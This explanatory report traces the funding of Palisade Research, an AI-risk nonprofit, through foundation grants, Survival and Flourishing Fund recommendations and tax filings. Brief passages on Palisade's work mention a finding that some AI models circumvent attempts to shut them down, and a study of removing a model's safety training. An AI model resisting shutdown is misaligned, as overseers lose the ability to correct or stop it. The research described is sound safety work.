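# How Palisade Research is funded

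## Palisade Research and where its money is recorded

Palisade Research is a small American nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, especially in hacking and resisting human control, and presents the results to policymakers and the public. Jeffrey Ladish founded it in 2023 and is its executive director. It depends on grants and donations. Most of the money that funders have announced for it comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, and Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy when it made its grants to Palisade in 2024 and 2025. Tallinn gives on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations for him and a few other donors. The donors then pay the grants themselves.

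No single document lists who has paid Palisade, how much and when. The information is scattered across records that different people made for different purposes, and some of those records cover the same money.

### The organisation and its mission

Ladish came to AI risk from computer security. Through his consulting firm, Gordian, he helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), a short biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). Palisade Research says on its team page that he has also advised the White House, the Department of Defense and congressional offices.

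The same page lists 18 people, nine of them with research or engineering titles. The rest include a head of policy in Washington, a head of science communication who used to write and direct for the YouTube channel Veritasium, and several people in operations. Palisade probably pays fewer than 18 full-time salaries, since at least one senior researcher is also acting director of another organisation, AI Impacts.

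Palisade's board is much smaller. Impala's *Palisade Research*, a profile on a website for grantseekers and grantmakers, lists three members: Ladish, Kyle Scott (who is also the treasurer) and "Blake Borgenson". The third name is one letter different from Blake Borgeson, who appears as a funder alongside Tallinn in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the announcement of a separate grant round on AI hardware. "Borgenson" may well be a misspelling of the same man's name, but neither record confirms this.

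Palisade has a clearer link to a funder, SFF, through its head of strategy, Eli Tyre. Palisade says Tyre also supports grantmaking at SFF but does not describe what that work involves. SFF did not name Tyre among the evaluators for its 2024 and 2025 rounds, though some evaluators in both rounds chose to stay anonymous.

Palisade is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US tax category for charities, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Granted AI's *Palisade Research Inc*, another profile compiled for grantseekers, dates the tax authority's ruling to 2024, a year after Palisade was founded. The tax data lists an address in Dover, Delaware, while Palisade's donation page gives one in Berkeley, California. Both list the same employer identification number, 93-1591014, which makes it more reliable than the address for matching records.

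Palisade has restated its mission several times, and two versions appear in its tax filings. In the filing for 2023, which Lucido's *Palisade Research* reproduces, Palisade said its current work focused on "cybersecurity deception and persuasion" (the comma is missing in the original) and on how such capabilities might affect the risk of humanity "becoming permanently disempowered by AI systems". The filing for 2024, which Impala reproduces, drops deception and persuasion from the mission, which is now to research the offensive capabilities of today's AI systems to better understand "the risk of losing control to AI systems forever". Palisade has since changed the wording again on its website, where it describes helping people and institutions avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents".

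Palisade feared losing control of AI from the start. In 2023 it gave this as its reason for studying hacking, deception and persuasion, and by 2024 loss of control was the stated focus of its work. Its output shifted in roughly the same way. In July 2024 it released a voice-cloning demonstration and a browser extension that slants web pages, and in July 2025 it reported that some AI models circumvent attempts to shut them down. It worked on hacking throughout this period.

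Funders did not update their descriptions as Palisade's work changed. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2024) records a June 2024 grant and describes Palisade as studying "hacking, deception, and persuasion". Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2025) uses the same wording for a grant made eleven months later. A grant page is therefore weak evidence of what the grantee was doing at the time.

### Four kinds of record

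Funders' announcements are the best evidence of what a funder meant to give, but they do not establish that the money was paid. They give an amount, a date or grant round, and a purpose. For Palisade the purpose is always general support, meaning that it may spend the grant on any of its work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that some of the listed grants might not happen if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to finalise. (The S-Process is SFF's method of turning evaluators' estimates of the value of each extra dollar into recommended amounts.) A sum listed by SFF can also have no payer, because SFF published a second list that year, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), of recommendations beyond what Tallinn was funding, in the hope that other donors would fund them.

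Announced amounts also change. Open Philanthropy notes on its page for the June 2024 grant that it updated the amount in August, but the page lists only the new amount.

Tax filings are a more direct record of the money. The Form 990 is the yearly return in which a US nonprofit reports its revenue, spending and assets to the tax authority. Palisade's own return gives totals for the year but contains little information about donors, because US rules let a public charity leave their names out of the public copy. The returns of foundations that gave to Palisade identify some of these donors, because a foundation must list the organisations it gives to. Grantable's *Palisade Research* collects these entries and lists seven payers for 2024. The payers gave little detail about the purpose of their grants. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation wrote "Sciences", and only Effective Ventures Foundation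 USA came close to describing a subject, with "research on the impacts of AI".

The filings also reach the public late, and Grantable's data on Palisade cover only 2024. Most readers see the filings second-hand, on sites that extract the numbers automatically and sometimes get them wrong. Lucido, for instance, shows Palisade spending nothing in 2023 but ending the year with $85,000 less in assets than it had received in revenue, which is hard to reconcile for a new organisation.

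Donation pages show what Palisade was asking for and how urgently. Its profile on Every.org, a website through which charities collect gifts, is titled *Palisade Research* and listed a runway (the time it could keep operating on the money it held) of about seven months as of December 2025. Without new income, Palisade would therefore have run out of money around July 2026, which no filing would have shown so soon. The running total on the fundraiser *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, $52,667 when the page was saved, is much less informative because Palisade also invites donors to get in touch by email, and gifts made that way may not appear in the total.

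Palisade wrote these pages to raise money, so its claims need checking against the funder's own account. It told donors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would match their gifts up to $1,133,000. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists that figure as the total recommendation, with $928,000 of it set aside for matching.

Palisade Research keeps a dated list of its published work, with 20 entries from October 2023 to February 2026. A few entries are not research, such as the fundraiser and the launch of a YouTube channel. The list is good evidence of what Palisade finished and when, but readers cannot use it to match a paper to a grant, because general support pays for everything, including salaries, computing, rent and the policy team. The list also leaves out work that didn't lead to a publication, such as the briefings for officials and members of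 Congress that Palisade describes to donors.

### Why the figures cannot simply be added

The funding figures for 2024 don't match. The seven payers in Grantable's data reported a total of $1,659,528, and Coefficient Giving, which is not one of the seven, awarded $1,680,000 in June. These amounts alone add up to about $3.34 million, more than the $3.2 million that Impala lists as Palisade's entire revenue for the year.

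Timing could explain some of the excess. A funder may award a grant in one year and pay it over several, and the recipient may enter it in its accounts on another schedule. The two Good Ventures pages list only the month of the award and the total, not a payment schedule. The instalments are public for one early grant. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran alongside SFF's 2023 round with Tallinn as its largest funder, recommended $401,627 for Palisade in two parts, the first of $195,500.

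One grant can also appear on two websites. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy advised it on where to give, so both organizations' websites list the June 2024 grant of $1,680,000.

Donor-advised funds make duplicates harder to spot. These are accounts at a charity from which donors direct gifts. The charity is legally the giver, so its name is recorded, but the donor's may not be. National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, all among Palisade's seven payers, run such accounts for many people. If a donor announces a gift under his own name and pays it from such an account, the gift is recorded twice, once under the donor's name and once under the charity's, and the two entries may have nothing linking them.

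Something similar has probably happened with the largest payment on Grantable's list, $726,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give money away. After the first Lightspeed instalment, $206,127 from Lightspeed and $164,000 from SFF were still unpaid from Tallinn's 2023 recommendations. SFF recommended another $586,000 in 2024, but Palisade had already been due $230,000 of that as a Speculation Grant. SFF awards these grants quickly, before a round ends, and deducts them from any later recommendation in that round. Subtracting the grant leaves $356,000, which brings the total of the three amounts to $726,127, within $127 of what Founders Pledge reported.

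The most likely explanation is that Founders Pledge passed on Tallinn's money. This is an inference from arithmetic, and Founders Pledge described the payment's purpose only as funding "charitable activities". If the inference is right, adding the SFF recommendations to the Founders Pledge payment counts about $726,000 twice.

Most of SFF's 2025 recommendation is a Matching Pledge, a promise to add a set amount for each dollar that outside donors give by a deadline, up to a limit. Palisade receives this money only to the extent that those donors give.

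The table lists the known grants by date. Speculation Grants and Matching Pledges are already included in the SFF totals. The rows from tax filings may include money also listed in other rows.

| Date | Funder or paying body | Amount | What the record is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $164,000 | Recommendation | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
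| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $401,627 | Recommendation, in two instalments | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| June 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $1,680,000 | Award | Good Ventures |
| Second half of 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $586,000 | Recommendation, including a $230,000 Speculation Grant | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2024 | Founders Pledge | $726,000 | Payer's tax filing | Grantable |
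| 2024 | Good Forever Foundation | $300,000 | Payer's tax filing | Grantable |
| 2024 | National Philanthropic Trust | $200,000 | Payer's tax filing | Grantable |
| 2024 | Vanguard Charitable | $150,000 | Payer's tax filing | Grantable |
| 2024 | Every.org | $105,528 | Payer's tax filing | Grantable |
| 2024 | Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $98,000 | Payer's tax filing | Grantable |
| 2024 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $80,000 | Payer's tax filing | Grantable |
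| May 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $1,843,463 | Award | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $1,133,000 | Recommendation, including a $205,000 Speculation Grant and a $928,000 Matching Pledge | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

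## Recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended money for Palisade in each of its main grant rounds since the second half of 2023. The amounts rose from $565,627 in that round, counting Lightspeed Grants, to $1,842,000 in autumn 2026. Most of the 2025 money depended on Palisade finding other donors. Dustin Moskovitz is to pay most of the 2026 money, and Jaan Tallinn the rest.

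### How the S-Process works

Survival and Flourishing Fund, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", calls its donors Funders and the people who evaluate applications Recommenders.

An application normally enters a round through a Speculation Grant, which every SFF applicant automatically requests. Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, decide who gets one. The grant provides money within about a month and guarantees that the application will be eligible for the round. SFF reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A Recommender can let in an application without one, but this is rare.

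The Recommenders then draw a marginal value function for each application they want to support, a curve showing the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. The curve usually falls, because an organisation's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its fifth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explained in 2023 that an algorithm takes each Recommender in turn and allocates money on their behalf, following their curves. For example, a Recommender might value the first $200,000 for Palisade at 10 points a dollar, anything beyond that at 4, and every dollar for another group at 6. The algorithm would send that Recommender's money to Palisade up to $200,000 and then to the other group.

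The Recommenders see the results, vote on which applications to discuss, debate them and redraw their curves. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, the Funder draws a curve for each Recommender, which determines how much of the budget is allocated according to that person's judgement. He can also adjust the final amounts and make grants that were not endorsed through the process.

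This design lets one enthusiastic Recommender fund a project that all the others would pass over. SFF intends the system to "favor funding things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns readers not to take the results as the group's average opinion. A large recommendation is therefore good evidence that at least one Recommender rated the organisation highly, but much weaker evidence of consensus. Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly disendorse it, which SFF marks with an asterisk. Palisade had no asterisks in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

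In 2024 SFF split its twelve Recommenders into three tracks. Six sat on the Main Track, three on a Fairness Track for using AI to empower disadvantaged people, and three on a Freedom Track about AI and concentrations of authority. Recommenders on any track could fund any application with guaranteed eligibility. SFF also added a simulated thirteenth evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the equally weighted average of the twelve Recommenders' curves. It favours applications that many people like moderately, but it accounted for only $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended that year. An organisation's total is the sum of what the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender gave it.

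### 2023 and 2024

Palisade's total was $565,627, made up of two Lightspeed instalments of $195,500 and $206,127 and $164,000 from SFF's own round. SFF's cumulative grant list gives $370,000 for Palisade in the second half of 2023. That figure leaves out the first Lightspeed instalment and evidently rounds the remaining $370,127. Adding the second instalment to the amount from SFF's own round also matches the list for other grantees, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the same round, where the result is $692,059 and the list gives $692,000.

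The odd cut-off probably comes from the order of decisions. Lightspeed chose its amounts first, and SFF took them into account in its own round to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. The $370,000 looks like the total that SFF's side chose, including the second Lightspeed instalment. The Future of Life Institute, the other Funder in SFF's round, gave Palisade nothing.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $586,000 for Palisade Research, all of it from the Main Track, where only four applicants got more. Some websites give $816,000 for the round because they count the $230,000 Speculation Grant, an advance on the $586,000, twice. The advance was unusually large, as most Speculation Grants in that round were $50,000 or less and many were $10,000 or $20,000.

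SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so the $80,000 that the foundation reported paying Palisade in 2024 may also have come from SFF.

The other two tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender gave Palisade nothing in 2024. Perhaps a few Main Track Recommenders were keen and the rest were lukewarm, or others may have liked Palisade but thought the Main Track had already given it enough.

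SFF's list of further funding opportunities shows that at least some evaluators saw value in giving Palisade more money. SFF reran its simulation with an extra $5 million in the budget, then with an extra $10 million. The simulation gave Palisade another $250,000 in the first case, the third-largest amount on the list, and another $410,000 in the second. These are alternative results of a simulation, so they should not be added together or counted as grants.

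### The 2025 recommendation and its Matching Pledge

The 2025 recommendation was nearly twice as large, at $1,133,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) attributed $477,000 to the Main Track, $441,000 to the Freedom Track, $216,000 to the Synthetic Mean Recommender and nothing to the Fairness Track (the amounts add up to $1,134,000 because of rounding). Support was clearly broader than in 2024. It probably also came from different people, since none of the Main Track Recommenders SFF named in 2024 were named again in 2025, though several in each year stayed anonymous.

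Part of the increase, however, may come from a change in the algorithm. SFF introduced Matching Pledges that year and gave applicants who asked for one a better chance of funding. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the calculation. The algorithm first works out what each organisation would get if there were no matching, and how valuable the Recommenders' curves make that grant. It then estimates the value again with the outside donations that the pledge should attract, allowing for the chance that the organisation will claim only part of it. The ratio of the two is a "leverage multiplier":

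multiplier = expected value including outside donations ÷ value of the grant alone

The algorithm multiplies every Recommender's curve for that organisation by this number and distributes the money again. For example, if a Recommender valued Palisade's next dollar at 4 points, a multiplier of 1.5 would raise that to 6, putting Palisade ahead of an organisation valued at 5 that had not asked for matching. Palisade's actual multiplier is unknown because SFF's announcement does not include it.

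Applicants choose their own matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar, and deadline. Palisade chose a one-to-one match and a deadline of 31 March 2026. A lower rate would have earned it a bigger boost but required it to raise more outside money.

SFF's 2025 announcement divides the $1,133,000 into a $205,000 Speculation Grant and a $928,000 Matching Pledge, while its cumulative list divides the same amount into $10,000 and a pledge of $1,123,000. SFF's rules would explain the difference. SFF deducts a Speculation Grant from the ordinary part of a recommendation first, and from the pledge only when the ordinary part has run out. Palisade's $205,000 advance would use up the $10,000, and the other $195,000 would come off the pledge, leaving the $928,000 in the announcement. This is an inference, because SFF does not show this calculation for Palisade.

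SFF's totals for 2025 include $880,000 of Speculation Grants whose payment was also conditional on matching. If $195,000 of Palisade's advance was of this kind, the totals are the same, but Palisade could count on only $10,000 and had to raise $1,123,000 from others to collect the rest.

The cumulative list shows $661,000 outright and a $650,000 pledge for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, while the announcement shows a $150,000 Speculation Grant and a $500,000 pledge. Under the deduction rule, the $150,000 should have been subtracted from the $661,000. Instead, the pledge in the announcement is $150,000 smaller, which would make sense if Lightcone's advance was conditional. Palisade's advance may also have been conditional, but neither record shows whether it was.

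Either way, the $1,133,000 limit that Palisade Research (2025) advertised to donors was too high. It was $10,000 too high if the conditional explanation is right, and $205,000 too high if the $928,000 in the announcement was all that remained to be matched.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists how much more Palisade would have received from a larger 2025 budget. An extra $5 million would have brought Palisade only $40,000, compared with $250,000 the year before. An extra $15 million would have brought it $460,000. The evaluators apparently thought the main recommendation had covered Palisade's most valuable needs and that other groups should come next.

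### The matching appeal

Palisade appealed to donors in December 2025, when it had about seven months of funding left. It said that reaching the matching goal would help it operate through 2026 and hire two to four more research engineers, plus two or three people for science communication.

By mid-2026, after the matching deadline, the Every.org page for *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* showed $52,667 raised. Palisade Research's profile on the same site showed four supporters. Matched one to one, those gifts would have drawn less than 6% of a $928,000 pledge.

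This low figure almost certainly understates what the appeal raised. It leaves out gifts that donors made elsewhere, and it may also miss some gifts made through Every.org, since donors could give to Palisade's general profile instead of the fundraiser. Only one of the six donor comments on that profile is labeled as linked to the fundraiser.

SFF also counts donations from foundations and companies, as well as individuals, toward a matching pledge. It excludes only money from SFF itself, from the round's Funders (directly or indirectly) and from any source the applicant has ruled out. The money has to arrive between the announcement of the pledge and the deadline, but the donor can have promised it earlier and need not have heard of the match. An instalment of one of Coefficient Giving's larger grants could therefore have qualified, unless Palisade had excluded that funder. Palisade might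 have claimed most of the pledge with one such payment.

For the small donors whom the appeal addressed, a gift of $100 brings in another $100 only if part of the matching pledge would otherwise have gone unclaimed. If large gifts would have used up the pledge anyway, the small donor's gift adds only $100 in total.

Neither SFF's grant list nor the fundraiser shows how much of the pledge Palisade finally received. An organisation can claim a pledge in parts, quarter by quarter, if each claim is for at least $10,000 in matching funds, so Palisade may have received anything from nothing to the full amount. In November 2026, nearly eight months after the deadline, SFF's list still showed the original $1,123,000. That figure is the amount offered, so including it in a total of what Palisade received could overstate the total.

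### The 2026 recommendation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund included Palisade again in its 2026 Main Round, with $482,000 from Tallinn and $1,360,000 from Moskovitz, both for general support. Neither amount is marked as a Matching Pledge, so Palisade should not have to raise anything to receive them.

Moskovitz did not fund SFF's 2023, 2024 or 2025 rounds. When SFF invited applications for 2026, it named Tallinn as the only Funder and expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in the Main Round. The total came to $63.64 million, and much of the increase came from Moskovitz. Only three organisations received more from him than Palisade did.

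Tallinn's amount in 2026 was smaller than in 2024 and less than half of what he had offered in 2025. Moskovitz is not really a new backer, since he is one of the donors behind Good Ventures. The 2026 recommendation gives Palisade more money and more certainty than the 2025 one, but it still relies on Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes. SFF planned to distribute the money between the announcement and the end of the year, so some of it may not have arrived yet.

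Set against the size of each round, Palisade's recommendations look much steadier than the dollar amounts suggest.

| Round | Recommended for Palisade | Expected distribution, whole round | Palisade's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed Grants | $565,627 | $21.29 million | 2.7% |
| 2024 | $586,000 | $19.86 million | 3.0% |
| 2025 | $1,133,000 | $34.92 million | 3.2% |
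| 2026 Main Round | $1,842,000 | $63.64 million | 2.9% |

The amount SFF recommended for Palisade more than tripled in three years, while Palisade's share of the total stayed close to 3%. Nearly all the growth came from SFF having more money to distribute. If the rounds shrink, Palisade's support will probably shrink too, even if the evaluators think highly of its work.

### Palisade staff and SFF

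Palisade Research's staff page mentions Eli Tyre's work on SFF's grantmaking but does not describe it. This work matters because SFF has repeatedly recommended money for Palisade, his employer. SFF's homepage has biographies of several people who founded or run it, but not of Tyre. One is of Andrew Critch, who set up SFF with Tallinn's support.

There is no evidence that Tyre had any part in the recommendations for Palisade, but SFF discloses too little to rule it out. In its 2025 announcement, SFF did not disclose whether any Recommender had declared a conflict of interest, and it left three of the twelve Recommenders anonymous. Speculators may also stay anonymous.

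In at least one S-Process round, Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and voted on them at the first meeting. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation concerned, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it. If SFF still applies these rules, a Palisade employee serving as a Recommender could not have directed money to Palisade.

SFF's public guidance for 2026 does not mention a similar rule for Speculators, though it refers them to separate instructions. A conflict at that stage would matter less in Palisade's case, because SFF deducted the $230,000 and $205,000 advances from larger recommendations. The Speculators helped Palisade enter the rounds and affected when it got the money, but they did not increase the totals.

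## Other grants, private donors and tax filings

Coefficient Giving has awarded Palisade about $3.8 million in grants, and the first of these grants made up more than half of Palisade's revenue in 2024. Palisade's tax return for that year also shows consulting income and a large surplus. The return matches what funders reported giving, to the dollar, once $468,000 is moved into the previous year.

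### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving made its first grant to Palisade, for $1,680,000, in June 2024. Good Ventures lists a second grant of $1,843,463 in May 2025. Coefficient Giving has since restated the 2025 support as two grants totalling $2,123,463, which is $280,000 more. This brings its total to $3,803,463. Palisade did not have to raise matching donations to receive any of this money.

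By the end of 2025, SFF had recommended at most $1.36 million for Palisade without a matching condition, plus the $928,000 pledge. Coefficient Giving's total was well above these two amounts combined. SFF's 2026 round narrowed the gap between the two grantmakers, but mostly with Moskovitz's money. Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna account for about $5.2 million since 2024, including Coefficient Giving's grants. Tallinn accounts for about $1.8 million since 2023, plus whatever Palisade claimed of the pledge.

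There is no known 2026 grant to Palisade from Coefficient Giving itself. Moskovitz's money through SFF may have taken the place of one, or there may be an unannounced grant. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to funders in the field, counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants and notes that Coefficient Giving also makes non-public ones.

### Revenue, spending and pay

Siviq, a website that republishes tax returns line by line, has Palisade's Form 990 for 2024. The return also repeats the main figures for 2023.

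| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $669,000 | $2,887,428 |
| Consulting and research income | $0 | $344,829 |
| Total revenue | $669,000 | $3,232,257 |
| Spending | $119,876 | $1,508,831 |
| Surplus | $549,124 | $1,723,426 |
| Cash at year end | $200,759 | $1,945,031 |
| Net assets at year end | $549,124 | $2,272,551 |

According to these figures, Palisade spent $119,876 in 2023, while Lucido lists zero spending for that year. Lucido's zero is almost certainly an error, because Palisade's revenue minus $119,876 exactly equals its net assets. None of the spending was on salaries, which fits Lucido's report that all three officers were unpaid.

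The consulting income is the only part of Palisade's revenue that did not come from donors. The return describes the work only as "consulting / research" and does not name a client. The same $344,829 appears among the sums that others still owed Palisade at the end of 2024, so it had not yet collected any of the money.

Contract research was the largest expense in 2024, at $545,117, or 36% of spending. Siviq's summary table leaves this item out, though it is in the raw data further down the page. Palisade spent another $331,625 on its own employees, $163,291 on information technology and $113,301 on conferences and meetings. Fundraising cost $28,761, about one cent for each dollar of contributions.

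Palisade had three employees that year. The return also lists 18 people doing research in Europe, at a cost of $336,070. The form's headcount includes contractors, and most or all of the 18 must have been contractors, since Palisade had so few employees.

Ben Weinstein-Raun, a senior researcher, was the best-paid employee and received $181,976 including benefits. Ladish received $117,578 for an average of 30 hours a week. Two contractors earned more than Ladish. Charlie Rogers-Smith received $179,200 for management, and Dmitrii Volkov received $162,000 for research. The other two board members were unpaid. The board set Ladish's pay without him, using figures from similar organisations.

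Palisade's cash at the end of 2024 would have lasted about 15 months at that year's rate of spending. In December 2025, after another large grant, it had only about seven months of funding left, so its spending must have risen sharply. A rough estimate of its 2025 spending is $2.6 million, assuming that the May 2025 grant arrived in full, that Palisade had no other income and that it measured its runway at its current rate of spending. The estimate would be higher if Palisade had other income and lower if the grant was paid in instalments.

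The 2025 return would give the actual figure, but the latest return on Siviq is for 2024. Palisade's accounting year starts in January, so its 2025 return was due in May 2026, or in November with the usual extension. Palisade may already have filed it, since returns often take months to appear on sites like Siviq. Palisade says in its 2024 return that it provides its financial statements on request, and an auditor has checked that year's statements.

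### The seven payers of 2024

At least six of the seven payers that Grantable lists for 2024 pass on other people's money, and those six paid 82% of the $1,659,528 total.

| Payer | Amount | Whose money it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | $726,000 | Jaan Tallinn's |
| Good Forever Foundation | $300,000 | The foundation's own |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $200,000 | Unnamed holders of donor-advised funds |
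| Vanguard Charitable | $150,000 | Unnamed holders of donor-advised funds |
| Every.org | $105,528 | People who gave through the website |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $98,000 | A project that it sponsored |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $80,000 | Unnamed holders of donor-advised funds |

Effective Ventures was a fiscal sponsor, meaning that it let projects that were not separate charities use its legal status and accounts. One of them was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small and medium-sized grants for work on AI risk and other long-term problems. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* that the fund was leaving Effective Ventures. The $98,000 could have been one of the fund's grants, but Effective Ventures had other projects, and the stated purpose of the money, "research on the impacts of AI", fits several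 of them.

### Reconciling the 2024 figures

Together, the seven payments and Coefficient Giving's June 2024 grant exceed Palisade's total revenue for the year by $107,271. The true gap is larger because revenue includes the consulting income and $15,900 of non-cash gifts. Subtracting these from the revenue on Palisade's return leaves $2,871,528 in cash contributions, exactly $468,000 less than the known grants.

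Most of the discrepancy comes from timing, because Palisade records a grant when the donor promises it, which may be well before the money arrives. According to Siviq's data, donors owed Palisade $375,000 at the start of 2024, which it had already counted as 2023 revenue. Nearly all of it was probably the unpaid part of Tallinn's 2023 recommendations, which SFF's cumulative list rounds to $370,000. The rounded figure removes the $127 difference between Tallinn's unpaid recommendations and the Founders Pledge payment, which makes it much more likely that Founders Pledge was passing on his money.

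Palisade may have had to wait for the money until the tax authority recognised it as a charity. Granted AI dates that recognition to 2024, and many charities will not make an ordinary grant to an organisation without it.

Moving $370,000 back to 2023 leaves a gap of $98,000, the same amount that Effective Ventures paid. Effective Ventures may have made that payment in late 2023, during an accounting year that ended in 2024. That timing would fit Palisade's 2023 accounts, which record $294,000 in cash from donors. The first Lightspeed instalment and the Effective Ventures payment total $293,500.

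| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's June 2024 grant | $1,680,000 |
| Seven payments listed by Grantable | + $1,659,528 |
| Tallinn's money already counted in 2023 | − $370,000 |
| Effective Ventures payment, if counted in 2023 | − $98,000 |
| Non-cash gifts | + $15,900 |
| Contributions on Palisade's 2024 return | = $2,887,428 |

Nobody has confirmed these steps, but a match to the dollar is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since both adjustments also fit the 2023 accounts.

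The return gives little support for another explanation, that Coefficient Giving spread its June grant over several years. A firm promise of money for 2025 would be included in the pledges donors still owed at the end of 2024, which totaled only $100,195. (Impala shows the amounts owed to Palisade rising that year, but only because it combines pledges with the unpaid consulting fee.) Coefficient Giving changed the size of the grant in August 2024, and the full updated amount fits within Palisade's contributions for that year.

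The sum would count the same money twice if one of the seven payers had passed on the June grant. This is unlikely, because the reconciliation only works if the grant came on top of their payments. An intermediary does seem to have been involved, though, and the evidence is in the part of the return that tests whether a charity has broad public support.

For that test, Palisade had to add up how much each large donor gave above $71,129, which was 2% of Palisade's total support since 2023. Gifts from other publicly supported charities are exempt. Palisade reported a total excess of $353,242. The Good Forever Foundation's $300,000 gift is $228,871 over the threshold, and the first Lightspeed instalment of $195,500 is $124,371 over. These two amounts add up to exactly the total Palisade reported.

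That leaves nothing for the $1,680,000 grant. If Good Ventures, a private foundation, had paid it directly, the excess would have been about $1.6 million higher. Either Palisade made a mistake on the test or the money came through a publicly supported charity, perhaps from a donor-advised fund. Grantable lists no payment that large, so its list of payers is probably incomplete.

The reconciliation also suggests who paid SFF's $230,000 advance in 2024. If the eight known grants cover all of Palisade's cash contributions, the advance must be among them. The payments from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where SFF has an account, and Vanguard Charitable total exactly $230,000. With this many payments to combine, the match could be a coincidence, so this inference is weaker than the one about Founders Pledge.

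If it is right, Coefficient Giving supplied 58% of Palisade's contributions in 2024 and Tallinn 20%. Other donors gave about $621,000, nearly half of it from the Good Forever Foundation. Impala's claim that no funder provided 50% or more of Palisade's revenue is therefore probably wrong. The June grant alone was 52% of revenue, but Impala lists only the same seven payments as Grantable.

### The Navigation Fund and Manifund

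Neither the Navigation Fund nor Manifund, two other funders of AI safety work, is known to have given Palisade a grant. The Navigation Fund is the foundation of Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency billionaire. It was founded in November 2023 and aims to give $20 million in grants a year, according to *The Navigation Fund*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum.

Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who choose what to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026, and none went to Palisade. They went mostly to smaller projects. Many grants were under $10,000, and the largest recipient, the research group Forethought, got $365,000 from five regrantors.

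Palisade's own accounts are the best evidence for 2023 and 2024. If the reconciliation is right, they leave no room for another cash grant in 2024 and only about $5,500 of unexplained revenue in 2023. Either funder could still have given through one of the seven payers, such as National Philanthropic Trust, but nothing suggests that it did.

### Individual donors

Most individual donors do not appear by name in these records, whether they gave through donor-advised funds or through Every.org, which reported its 2024 payment as a single sum.

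Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of the technology industry, left a public comment on the Every.org page calling Palisade's work "critical". Aaron Silverbook, Paul Boulier and Simon Lermen, who has worked with Palisade, also commented. Cameron Thomson commented on behalf of the Good Ancestor Foundation, so at least one of the fundraiser's four supporters was probably an institution. The page does not show how much any commenter gave, but the four supporters gave an average of about $13,000.

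Michael Dickens, a private donor who publishes his reasoning, reviewed 28 organisations in 2024 and named Palisade one of his five top candidates. The others were the AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dickens preferred advocacy to policy research and wanted to support groups that put reducing existential risk first and were willing to work against AI companies.

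As a rule of thumb, Dickens did not want to fund anything that Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought it 80% likely that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy. The person who had investigated Palisade's grant for Open Philanthropy then commented that it had recently funded Palisade, and that they were glad Dickens was excited about the work too. In the same discussion, Dickens described Open Philanthropy's support as only weak to moderate evidence against an organisation. He said the rule had not really affected his choices, because he could look at what each group was doing.

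Dickens's view is useful because he reached it without deferring to Palisade's main funder. But he worked from public information, so he was poorly placed to judge Palisade's private briefings for officials. He also did not ask the organisations to check his notes, and he later corrected what he had written about one of them. Being a top candidate did not guarantee Palisade a donation from him, and he is not among the donors named on its Every.org page.

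## What the funded research and demonstrations produced

Palisade Research's output grew along with its income. It lists one publication for 2023, seven for 2024 and nine for 2025, not counting the fundraiser. The grants were for general support, so a study's date does not show which grant paid for it.

Dates can at least rule out some grants as the main source of funding for particular work. Coefficient Giving awarded its first grant in June 2024. Palisade released three pieces of work in the first eleven days of July, so it must have built them largely with earlier money. SFF's 2026 money came after all the 2026 work in the table.

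| Year | Main grants announced | Main work released |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.57 million | Study of removing a model's safety training |
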